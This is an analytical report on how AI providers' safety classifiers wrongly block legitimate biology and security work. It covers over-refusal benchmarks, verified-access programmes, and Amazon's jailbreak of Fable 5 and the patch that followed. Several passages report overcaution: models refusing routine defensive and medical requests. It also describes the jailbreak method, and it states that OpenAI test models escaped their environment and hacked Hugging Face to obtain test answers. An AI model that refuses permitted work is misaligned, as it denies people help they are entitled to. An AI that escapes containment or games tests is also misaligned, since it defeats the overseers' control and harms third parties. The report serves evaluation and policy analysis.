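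The researchers couldn't tell whether the biology classifier was responsible, because the questions looked nothing like Anthropic's example of dangerous research. It probably was, because Anthropic was diverting most biology requests at the time, and developers get a refusal by default.

A medical student who can't get help with an exam question has lost a legitimate use of the model. But if Anthropic intended the block, its later definition would not count the block as a false positive.

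Fable 5 also refused routine security work. Moussouris, quoted by Willison (2026), reported that it refused when researchers asked it to review open-source code with known flaws and new code containing flaws they had planted. By October, Anthropic's help page listed secure code review among the tasks anyone could do with its generally available models.

### What the 5% average hides

An overall fallback rate is the average of the rates in each field, weighted by the field's share of sessions. The next table uses hypothetical numbers.

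| Field | Share of all sessions | Sessions in the field with a fallback | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 2% | 90% | 1.80 points |
| Security | 3% | 50% | 1.50 points |
| Everything else | 95% | 1% | 0.95 points |
| All sessions | 100% | 4.25% | 4.25 points |

In this example, the provider could truthfully report fallbacks in under 5% of all sessions even though they occur in 90% of biologists' sessions. Any field that accounts for less than 5% of all sessions could have a fallback in every one of its sessions without pushing the overall rate above 5% by itself.

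The average can also improve because users leave. If the biologists in the table stop using the model, the overall rate falls from 4.25% to 2.5%, although the classifier is no more accurate.

Counting sessions also treats large and small losses as equal, so a fallback on a single trivia question counts the same as one that interrupts hours of work.

In another respect, the figure overstates the harm to legitimate users, because it counts correct blocks along with wrong ones. It also dates from launch, before the June patch increased false positives in coding and later retraining reduced them.

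### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff used AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and exploit code from the log. The staff then used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. With AI, the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

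Hugging Face didn't name the commercial models at first. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which had "refused a large part of that work". Anthropic classes investigating a break-in as benign in its July list, so these blocks appear to be errors by the company's own standard.

The attacker was a group of OpenAI's own models. OpenAI (2026) said it had been testing their hacking abilities with reduced refusals and without the classifiers it uses in its products. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. The defenders therefore faced safeguards that the attacker did not, although ordinary criminals can't normally use OpenAI's models with these safeguards reduced or removed.

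The case shows that safeguards can obstruct a real emergency response, but not that they usually do. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) likewise treats the incident as a preliminary example that doesn't establish a general failure of commercial models. SANS, an organisation that trains security professionals, predicted that security chiefs would recognise the problem immediately, but gave no count of similar cases. Hugging Face didn't state in its disclosure how much time it lost to the refusals. The company advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but added that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

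### Testing with legitimate requests

A better way to estimate the false positive rate is to collect requests from a field, have experts confirm that they are legitimate, and count how many the system blocks. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, using 2,390 requests from a US student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Everyone who wrote a request had a legitimate reason for it. The requests went to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

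| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a computer more difficult to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| All tasks | 12.2% |

These rates count vague, unhelpful answers as refusals. They come from research on how safety training in 2024 models affected defenders, so they don't measure how often a current classifier would block the same work. An average can also hide large differences between defenders. One who mostly reads logs would have had no trouble, while one who hardens systems would have been refused on more than two out of five requests.

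Campbell and colleagues also found that models refused 21.8% of requests in which defenders said they had authorization, compared with 11.6% of other requests. When the researchers removed those statements from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned to associate these claims with misuse because attackers make them too.

Requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest. The rate was 50% for those that also claimed authorization, but this figure is much less reliable because the sample was so small. The published percentages imply that only about 120 requests contained the sensitive words, and that only about ten of those also claimed authorization.

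The biology benchmark *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 141 protein-design requests in 47 sets of three. Each set repeats the same task with a different target: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and one that is a toxin or comes from an organism under the strictest controls. In May, before the release of Fable 5, the researchers sent each request five times to each of 19 models. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across the models.

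A low refusal rate isn't necessarily good, since a model that answers everything will also help with dangerous work. Weidener and colleagues therefore used Youden's J, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups. In this setting, it can be written as

J = share of high-risk requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although it ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the high-risk requests. It had apparently become stricter by refusing more of the safer requests. This evidence supports the April complaints and doesn't depend on who chose to complain.

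However, the measure counts refusing the high-risk requests as correct, and some of those may be legitimate too. One request is for a protein that binds tightly to a toxin from the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, which might be the beginning of a treatment. The researchers sorted requests by the official risk classification of the target, which doesn't determine whether the work is dangerous. Experts would need to judge each task before a provider could use the score to set its policy.

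Refusal counts can also miss partial help. Nine of 18 models hedged their answers to some high-risk requests but still provided assistance. A simple count would record such an answer as acceptance, even if it didn't give the user enough to continue.

### Why older benchmarks show little

The first benchmarks for excessive refusal used questions that only sound dangerous, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" from XSTest, which contains 250 safe prompts. Current models have largely learned to answer these, so a near-perfect score reveals little about how a model would respond to a virologist. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the older tests for excessive refusal were close to saturated in an experiment that gave six models 7,664 prompts each from ten public collections.

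The researchers also looked for requests that a model refused on some of four attempts and answered on others. They found between 9 and 144 per model. Testing each request only once can therefore miss refusals that a regular user will eventually encounter.

Results from one benchmark may not carry over to another. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), several models refused far more safe requests on XSTest than on OR-Bench, a much larger collection. Two automated judges gave nearly identical refusal rates, so the difference probably came from the questions rather than the grading. A provider that wants to know how its classifier affects hospital staff needs to test it on questions they ask.

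### Abandoned tasks, audits and appeals

Another measure is how many tasks the safeguards leave unfinished. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents in computer environments with strict security rules. A provider's safeguards ended 73 trials, 70 of which counted as failures. Of those failures, 19 were on tasks that the researchers had deliberately blocked, and 51 were on tasks with a known solution.

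Some agents might have failed those 51 trials anyway, so the safeguards prevented at most 51 successes. The most common intervention was a cybersecurity refusal from Claude Opus 5. One protein-design task triggered Anthropic's safeguards but not OpenAI's, which would matter to a biologist choosing between the two.

Providers can estimate how often safeguards wrongly block legitimate users in real use by having experts review a random sample of blocked sessions. Suppose a field has 10,000 sessions and 1,500 of them trigger a fallback. Experts review 300 of these and judge 285 (95%) to be harmless. The provider can then estimate that about 1,425 of the fallbacks were wrong, or roughly 14% of all sessions in the field. Anthropic retains Fable 5 traffic partly to identify false positives, so it has the records for such a review.

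Appeals are easier to study but less representative, because people appeal only if they notice the block, have time to argue and expect to win. If 90% of appeals succeed, many blocks were clearly wrong, but the error rate across all blocks may differ. Blocks on customers the provider has already vetted are more informative, because the provider has accepted that their work is legitimate. The few reports of Opus 4.7 blocking approved security users are therefore more serious than their number suggests.

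### Defenders who switch models

Wrongful blocks could also weaken security indirectly, if defenders abandon the safest commercial models for less capable ones. Hugging Face is the best-documented example. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that tools that refuse to examine malicious code or flag the defender's account are dangerous to rely on during an attack (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, argued that there was no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese models handle easily.

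Delangue's business depends on open models, and Sacks used the incident to argue that safeguards were making American companies less competitive. Neither supplied figures on how many defenders had switched. Hugging Face's loss may have been small, since GLM-5.2 was about as good as Claude Opus 4.8, according to reports cited by Forlini. Running it in-house also kept the stolen credentials in the log away from outside companies. A hospital with no suitable hardware and nobody to set up the model would have lost much more time.

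Blocked users don't necessarily move to unguarded models. Cursor advised its customers to try commercial models: GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro or Anthropic's own Sonnet 4.6. After the attack, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users, giving Hugging Face another option for future incidents.

Becker argued that blocking security work does little to stop serious attackers, because they run their own models and wouldn't risk revealing a valuable exploit to Anthropic. This is plausible for skilled groups, but less so for amateurs, who are more likely to use whatever is easiest to get. Providers could find out how many defenders they are losing by comparing security customers' use of a model before and after a wrongful block, and by asking those who leave what they use instead.

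## Reducing false positives by retraining and by verifying users

A provider can reduce false positives by retraining its classifier, or by verifying its users and relaxing the safeguards for those it trusts. Retraining helps when the wording of a request shows that it is harmless, as with a patient's question about a blood test. It can't help a penetration tester whose request reads exactly like an attacker's, so Anthropic and OpenAI have also set up verified access programmes.

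### Retraining the biology classifier

Fable 5 launched with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, the over-blocking became a running joke, and some users' sessions stopped partway through a task.

Raising the threshold would have been a poor fix. Suppose the classifier gave a question about a blood test a score of 0.90 and a dangerous toxicology question a score of 0.92. A threshold that allowed the first would barely catch the second, and a slight rewording could get the second through. The classifier had to learn to score the blood test question much lower.

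Anthropic spent several weeks on this and announced the result on 7 August 2026. It first rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses of biology in detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then produced new training data from the revised constitution, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still flagged harmful and dual-use research while allowing more of everything else.

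Attackers can also imitate detailed exceptions. If the rules allow a doctor's question about a patient, someone can disguise a dangerous question as a doctor's. A revised classifier therefore needs new jailbreak tests as well as a new count of false positives. Anthropic says it requires its classifiers to withstand jailbreaks, but its announcement gives no test results for this version.

In Anthropic's testing, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. The remaining fallbacks include the research questions that Anthropic still blocks on purpose. If the new classifier catches as much dangerous work as the old one, at least 85% of the old fallbacks were on requests that Anthropic had no lasting reason to block.

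Anthropic described the same figure differently in September, as an 85% drop for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, which could be a smaller improvement. If 800 of the 1,000 fallbacks were on elementary questions and 200 were on research, an 85% drop in the first group would leave 120 of those plus all 200 research fallbacks, a total drop of only 68%. The two descriptions agree only if research questions made up very few of the original fallbacks. That is plausible, since far more people ask about their symptoms than about molecular design.

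Either way, the improvement mostly helped patients, students and clinicians, and a virologist would have noticed little change. The remaining fallbacks became less of a drawback for everyone, because by August flagged biology questions went to Opus 5 instead of the older Opus 4.8.

### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

Anthropic reported further reductions with its next two releases, but it counted something slightly different each time.

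| Change | Reported reduction | What Anthropic counted | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology retraining, August | About 85% | Biology fallbacks across its products | Fable 5 at launch |
| Fable 5.1, September | About 60% | Cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session | Fable 5's previous safeguards |
| Fable 5.2, November | About 55% overall: 60% in cybersecurity, 40% in biology | Blocks in Claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork, an agent for office work | Fable 5.1 |

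Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, for the security news site Help Net Security, that the November figures come from early testing. If nearly all the blocks were for cybersecurity or biology, the overall drop of 55% implies that about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity, since 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%.

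Multiplying the successive reductions gives a rough estimate of the total change. Fable 5.2 would make about 84% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5 did before September (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16), and about 91% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5 did at launch (0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09). The cybersecurity estimate is especially rough because the first reduction covers only Claude Code, while the second covers three products.

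Readers can also easily count the same improvement twice. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) included the 85% reduction in its report on the launch of Fable 5.1, but the reduction had already reached Fable 5 users in August.

### Greater accuracy or more permission

Anthropic's September announcement describes the cybersecurity improvement both as 60% fewer false positives and as about 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session. These measures differ because interventions also include correct blocks and blocks of the vulnerability searches that Anthropic used to stop on purpose and now allows. The second description is safer to rely on.

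Suppose that Fable 5's classifiers intervened 100 times, 25 of them on vulnerability searches that the new rules allow. If 40 interventions remain, the new permission accounts for 25 of the 60 that disappeared. The other 35 disappeared because the classifier became more accurate, its threshold was raised, or both. Anthropic could measure and publish the real split by having experts label a sample of old sessions under both sets of rules, then running the old and new classifiers on that sample.

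The split matters because the three changes carry different risks. Allowing vulnerability searches gives attackers some help, which Anthropic decided to accept. Raising the threshold lets more harmful requests through in every category. Only better accuracy reduces false positives without helping attackers. Anthropic probably didn't rely much on a higher threshold for Fable 5.1, since it deliberately kept a wide safety margin and acknowledged that the model's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

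The August retraining is hard to categorize. Anthropic changed the rules, but it had never considered questions about lab results dangerous. It had blocked them because its first classifier couldn't reliably distinguish them from risky ones. The new rules were useful only because the retrained classifier could apply them.

Pogorelec lists penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research among the tasks that the classifiers still block on Fable 5.2. Anthropic also blocked all three on Fable 5.1, so new permissions probably explain less of the November reduction.

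### Harmful requests missed after retraining

Anthropic has published much less about whether the retrained classifiers miss more misuse. In August, it said only that the biology classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, and gave no miss rate from before or after the change. For Fable 5.1, it commissioned two outside organisations to test the cybersecurity safeguards and Gray Swan to run automated tests, and found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. It said Fable 5.2's safeguards were as robust as Fable 5.1's.

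The absence of a critical jailbreak is reassuring about the worst failures, but a classifier could still miss a larger number of ordinary harmful requests, and even a small increase could matter. Suppose a provider handles 10 million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, and wrongly blocks 100,000 of the rest. Retraining cuts the wrongful blocks by 85%, to 15,000. If a miss is as bad as 10,000 wrongful blocks, retraining is worthwhile as long as the new classifier misses at most eight more harmful exchanges. If a miss is as bad as 100,000 wrongful blocks, one more miss outweighs the benefit.

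Anthropic considers misuse of Fable 5's biological abilities potentially catastrophic, so the second ratio may be closer to its own view. The retraining was clearly good for ordinary users, but without miss rates, outsiders can't tell whether it reduced safety, or by how much.

### Why it helps to know who is asking

Some requests are ambiguous no matter how good the classifier is. A legitimate user can claim to have permission, but so can an attacker, and Campbell and colleagues found that models refused defenders more often when the defenders claimed authorization. Verifying users outside the conversation gives the provider evidence that a user can't produce just by typing.

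The decision rule for thresholds shows how much difference this evidence can make. In the earlier example, 0.1% of requests for a certain kind of exploit were malicious, which was above the blocking cut-off of about 0.01%, so the provider had to block them all.

Now suppose that the provider vets its users, and that the vetted group sends half of the legitimate requests but only 1% of the malicious ones. Out of a million requests, this group sends 499,500 legitimate ones and 10 malicious ones, so each of its requests has about a 0.002% chance of being malicious. For requests from everyone else, the chance rises to about 0.2%. Even though both groups type the same words, the provider should answer the vetted users and keep blocking the others.

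The vetting doesn't have to be perfect. In this example, it stays worthwhile until the vetted group sends about 50 malicious requests, or 5% of the total. But attackers have a strong reason to try to join, because only vetted users get the answers.

### Anthropic's verification programmes

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program originally had a single level of access and covered only Opus and Sonnet models. In October 2026, Anthropic added the Mythos models and divided the program into three tiers.

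| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, developing exploits and other offensive tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
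| Specialized Access | Authorized testing of critical systems such as power grids, research on the most severe techniques | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Applicants for every tier must prove their identity and describe their security work. The higher tiers also require evidence of a track record. A penetration testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or with public credit for a recently discovered vulnerability. A smaller firm with neither must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two testers with offensive security certifications, and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. A company's own testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

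Approval covers an organisation's work on its own systems. A security firm that wants to use the relaxed safeguards for its clients must apply again for each service it offers. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers send their own instructions to the model. Enterprise customers outside the programme can get some of Mythos 5.2's defensive value without direct access to the model through Claude Security, which uses it to scan code and suggest fixes.

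Approved users can still be blocked. Anthropic forbids election interference, sabotage that causes physical damage, and the other harms on its list in every tier. The programme relaxes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a question that touches on biology can still trigger a separate classifier. Anthropic also warns that its classifiers and the model itself may refuse work that a tier allows. In April, users whom Anthropic had approved for security work complained of such refusals.

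Some blocks have administrative causes. On many plans, approval has no effect until an administrator assigns access to particular users or projects. In Claude Console, the developer platform, an organisation that exceeds its user limit for one of the two higher tiers loses its programme access until it is back within the limit.

Anthropic developed the Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. Participants use Mythos with safeguards suited to professional life sciences research, while the safeguards for other fields stay in place. By late August, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants but still limited other biology and chemistry researchers to Opus models. It was also offering academic labs free credits and discounted plans, so a biology lab could get cheaper access to Claude before it could use the best model for its work. By November, organisations could apply to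 the programme.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI runs a similar programme, and *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described its three levels of access as of May: the standard GPT-5.5, the same model with fewer classifier refusals for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work such as penetration testing. OpenAI trained the Cyber version mainly to be more permissive, and did not intend it to be significantly more capable. This addresses refusals that come from the model's own training, which can turn away a verified user even when no classifier fires.

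OpenAI illustrated the levels with two requests. The first was for a proof of concept for a published flaw in React Server Components, which many websites use. Standard GPT-5.5 would flag the request or offer safer help, such as a tool to check for affected versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and instructions for using it. The second request was to try the exploit on a live server. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined, while GPT-5.5-Cyber built an exploit tool and tested it on a local copy of the vulnerable software.

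The second example also shows the limits of checking identity. The request did not show who owned the live server, so OpenAI would have to trust the tester to attack only systems they had permission to test. OpenAI says that to widen access responsibly, it needs to be surer of who users are, what they are targeting and whether they have permission to test it. An identity check mainly addresses the first of these, so OpenAI still blocks verified defenders from activities such as stealing credentials, deploying malware or exploiting third parties' systems.

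For biology, OpenAI asks applicants for a verifiable identity, an affiliation with an organisation, and a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to selected institutions that have service agreements with it. In describing the program, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can considerably hinder some researchers doing beneficial work.

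OpenAI's examples show what verification can change, but not how often it changes the outcome. To measure the benefit, a provider could run the same legitimate requests through a standard account and a verified one, then compare the number of blocks.

### Who is left out

Verified access favours people with a recognised employer. Independent researchers can get Anthropic's Defense Access, which covers confirming that a vulnerability is real, but only organisations can get the tier for writing exploits. Some software companies may not take a report seriously without a working exploit, so a freelance researcher could struggle to prove a flaw. Independent biologists have even fewer options, because OpenAI requires an institutional affiliation.

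Researchers outside the United States face additional obstacles. When Mythos 5.1 launched in September, Anthropic offered it only to a set of US organisations, though it said it was working with the government to include international partners. Anthropic also reviews every Specialized Access application with the US government. Members of Project Glasswing, its earlier access programme for defenders, moved into Specialized Access without new approval for current models.

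When deciding who qualifies, Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities to another purpose or compel the applicant to provide access. Anthropic could therefore refuse a hospital's security team because of the country the team works in, even if the team has done nothing wrong. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

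A serious argument for these national restrictions is that checking whether a scientist is honest doesn't establish what their employer will do with the results, as the Soviet programme Biopreparat showed. But the restrictions are crude, because they treat every defender in a country alike. The case for a strict rule is also stronger for advanced biology than for malware analysis, where a wrongful refusal can leave a real attack unexplained.

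### Delay

A two-day wait for Defense Access is reasonable for planned work but too long during a break-in. Hugging Face used AI to analyse the attack on its systems in hours, so access requested that morning would probably have come too late to help. Security teams need to apply before an emergency, and smaller organisations are less likely to know this.

Applicants wait longer for the higher tiers. By December, high demand had pushed Red Team reviews past the two-week target, and access to Mythos through outside cloud companies took about five more business days. Anthropic reduces the harm from the delay by granting applicants a lower tier, if they qualify for one, while it reviews the rest of their application. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

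Biologists waited much longer. Fable 5 launched on 9 June, and in September Anthropic still said only that it expected to open enrolment to scientists soon. For at least three months, most professional biologists could not use the new model's biological abilities, even if they were trustworthy users.

### Privacy

Verification requires people to provide information that the standard service may not need. Anthropic asks individual applicants for a physical government-issued photo ID and may ask for a live selfie. Some security researchers prefer to work under pseudonyms and would have to trust the company to protect their real identities.

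Anthropic also requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can detect misuse, except for organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. It plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. OpenAI is also concerned about use it can't see, and the website Botcrawl reported in April that OpenAI might restrict its more permissive models for customers who don't allow it to keep data.

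Data retention is a particular problem for incident response, because attack logs may contain stolen passwords or customer records. But monitoring is one of the few ways to notice that a vetted user has started attacking someone. Letting customers hold their own data is a sensible compromise, though an independent researcher is unlikely to qualify.

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* raises a broader worry about Fable 5's 30-day retention period. The research firm links the period to a White House order on sharing new models with the government before release, and concludes that safety monitoring and potential government visibility are now "adjacent concepts". But the order, as Forrester describes it, is voluntary and concerns models. Sharing a model before release doesn't give the government customers' conversations, so the link is weak evidence that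 retained data will reach officials.

### Stolen and misused accounts

A verified account is more valuable to an attacker than an ordinary one, whether the attacker steals it or buys access from a reseller. In the example above, the vetted group sent 10 malicious requests and vetting would stop being worthwhile at about 50, so an attacker with one stolen account could send the other 40 in an afternoon.

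Both companies therefore attach security conditions to access. Since 1 June, OpenAI has required individual users of its most capable and permissive cybersecurity models to turn on phishing-resistant account protection. Anthropic requires organisations with Defense Access to use multi-factor authentication and to replace their API keys, the codes that programs use to reach the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December, it will ban long-lived keys in that tier and require phishing-resistant login. The higher tiers also require background checks and devices that the organisation controls.

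These measures make theft harder, but they depend partly on applicants being honest, because organisations attest to their own security controls. They also do little about an approved tester who attacks a system without permission. To deal with that, the provider has to monitor use and withdraw access, which Anthropic reserves the right to do at its sole discretion. If the provider withdraws access by mistake, a tester could lose the tools in the middle of a client's project.

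## Patching one reported technique: Amazon's finding on Fable 5

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls that took the model offline. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported technique, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic had much less choice about the timing than it had when retraining its biology classifier. The episode is unusually well documented for a targeted patch, but Anthropic published few of the measurements needed to judge how well the patch works.

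### From release to suspension

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was testing Fable 5 in the week of its release on 9 June. Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak and promptly notified Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

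Sources gave conflicting accounts of the next day. An administration official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the government spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with no details of the threat.

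At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive requiring it to get government approval before offering either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national. US export rules treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order even covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and it suspended both models for everyone that evening.

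Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington over the weekend. On 26 June, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

Amazon's report was probably not the only cause of the shutdown. At least five other companies contacted senior officials beforehand, according to Axios. Herrera and Nolan cite Washington Post reporting that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched. Officials were already unhappy that Anthropic had expanded its list of organisations with access to Mythos, which included a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of having ties to China. Patching one technique could not have addressed those concerns.

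### What the researchers found

Amazon says it doesn't share details of its discussions with governments about security risks. The fullest public descriptions of its report come from Anthropic and from Moussouris, whom Anthropic asked to review it.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the suspension, describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the model identified a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. On 30 June, after reviewing the evidence for two weeks, the company added something the first statement had not mentioned: in one case, Fable 5 had also produced code demonstrating how a vulnerability could be exploited. This is the more serious part of the finding, because Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 block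 exploit development outright.

Moussouris described the same work differently. In her account for Luta Security, the model refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to fix it, and the researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the fixes.

Moussouris's test scripts and Anthropic's demonstration code may be the same thing, since a test of a security fix often triggers the original flaw. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, used a third term, "proof of concept", which means a small exploit that shows a flaw is real. He told Axios that the White House seemed alarmed by Fable 5's ability to write one (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026).

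None of these descriptions makes clear whether the code could only crash a program or could let an attacker take control of it. Either could reasonably be called a demonstration, but the second is much more dangerous.

### Anthropic's comparison tests

Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in the report. It found that many less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also named eight models that could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an exploit: Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, three versions of Opus, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7.

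These results suggest that the outputs in Amazon's report gave an attacker almost no uplift. Haiku is Anthropic's smallest line of models, and US export controls on Fable 5 do not restrict a Chinese model that people can download.

Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this conclusion, and it didn't publish its prompts or the number of attempts each model needed. However, the conclusion has some outside support. Stamos spoke with technical staff involved in the dispute and said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*.

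The larger weakness is that the tests covered only the flaws in the report, which Anthropic described as relatively simple. A test that every model passes can't show which model is stronger, or whether the same technique would have led Fable 5 to find difficult flaws that the other models miss. Anthropic said the technique exposed no abilities unique to its Mythos-class models. Stamos said nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for every security bug, and that Amazon wasn't claiming otherwise. Neither Anthropic nor Stamos published a test of the technique on harder code.

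The models performed alike on Amazon's examples because the examples were easy, so the comparison doesn't show that Mythos-class hacking abilities were oversold. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* took the comparison as support for that argument, but Mythos 5 had written working Firefox exploits ten times as often as Opus 4.8.

### The new classifier

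Working with the government, Anthropic trained an improved classifier to detect and block the behaviour in the report. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, as with Fable 5's other cybersecurity blocks.

Opus 4.8, the fallback model, was among the models that could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Anthropic had also said on 12 June that other public models could find the flaws without any bypass. Someone who repeats Amazon's work may get much the same result from Opus 4.8, unless its own safeguards intervene. The patch gives real protection only where Fable 5 would have done something that Opus 4.8 can't.

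Tom's Hardware made the related criticism that the classifier targets the reported prompt, leaves the model's abilities unchanged and does nothing about undiscovered techniques. The first two points are correct. The third is probably too strong, because a trained classifier usually recognises some requests that resemble its training examples. Anthropic said that the classifier targets the reported "behavior", which suggests that it covers more than one specific wording. But Anthropic published no results for other techniques, so it is unknown how much else the classifier blocks.

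Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. This is unsurprising, since programmers often ask AI models to fix code.

A classifier that reads the answer as well as the request could reduce false positives by allowing the repair and stepping in only if the model began to write an exploit. Anthropic hasn't explained which signs the new classifier relies on, but the increase in flagged debugging suggests that it often fires when the model hasn't begun to write one.

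### What "over 99%" measures

Anthropic's figure measures how often the safeguards block the specific technique in Amazon's report. It doesn't measure what share of all hacking attempts they stop, or what share of the requests they block are harmful. A classifier that blocked every request to fix code would score 100% on it.

Suppose users send a million requests to fix code, and 100 of them come from attackers using the reported technique. A classifier that blocks 99 of those might also flag 0.1% of the harmless requests, or about 1,000, or it might flag 5%, or about 50,000. The reported block rate would be 99% in both cases, but at 5% the classifier would be close to unusable for programmers.

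| Measurement | What Anthropic published |
|---|---|
| Share of attempts with the reported technique that are blocked | Over 99% |
| Number of attempts tested, and how much they varied | Nothing |
| Share of reworded attempts that are blocked | Nothing |
| False positive rate in coding and debugging | Higher than before, with no figure |
| Additional misuse stopped | Nothing |

Even a test with no misses would need roughly 300 independent attempts to establish a block rate above 99%. 300 near-copies of one prompt would be much weaker evidence than 300 varied prompts.

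The missing figure for reworded attempts is more important. An attacker who learns that a technique no longer works will change it, so the block rate on the original version soon no longer reflects what attackers do. A better test would be to give skilled people the patched model and a description of the old technique, then measure how long they take to get the same result another way.

Anthropic said of the remaining cases that, in a very small fraction, the model may provide information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. If so, the technique would produce harmful results even less often than the headline figure implies. Anthropic didn't explain who judged the level of detail or by what standard.

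The best outside evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) mentions this verdict only for the new safeguards, but Anthropic said that it covered the old ones too. If so, the verdict can't be used to tell how much the patch improved the safeguards, and CAISI praised safeguards that had not been enough to keep its own department from restricting the model.

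### Anthropic's claim that the case was borderline

Anthropic called the reported behaviour a borderline case. In its view, the technique had reached only into the safety margin. Readers can check this against the rules Anthropic published in July and the ones it adopted for Fable 5.1 in September.

| Behaviour in the Amazon report | Fable 5 rules, July | Fable 5.1 rules, September |
|---|---|---|
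| Fixing simple or known flaws | Allow | Allow |
| Finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction | Allow in source code |
| Writing code that demonstrates a flaw | Unclear, though exploit development is blocked | Allow inputs that demonstrate a known flaw, block working exploits |

The first two rows support Anthropic. The third is harder to classify under the July rules, which don't mention proofs of concept. The code could have been a legitimate test of a repair or the beginning of an exploit, depending on how much it did.

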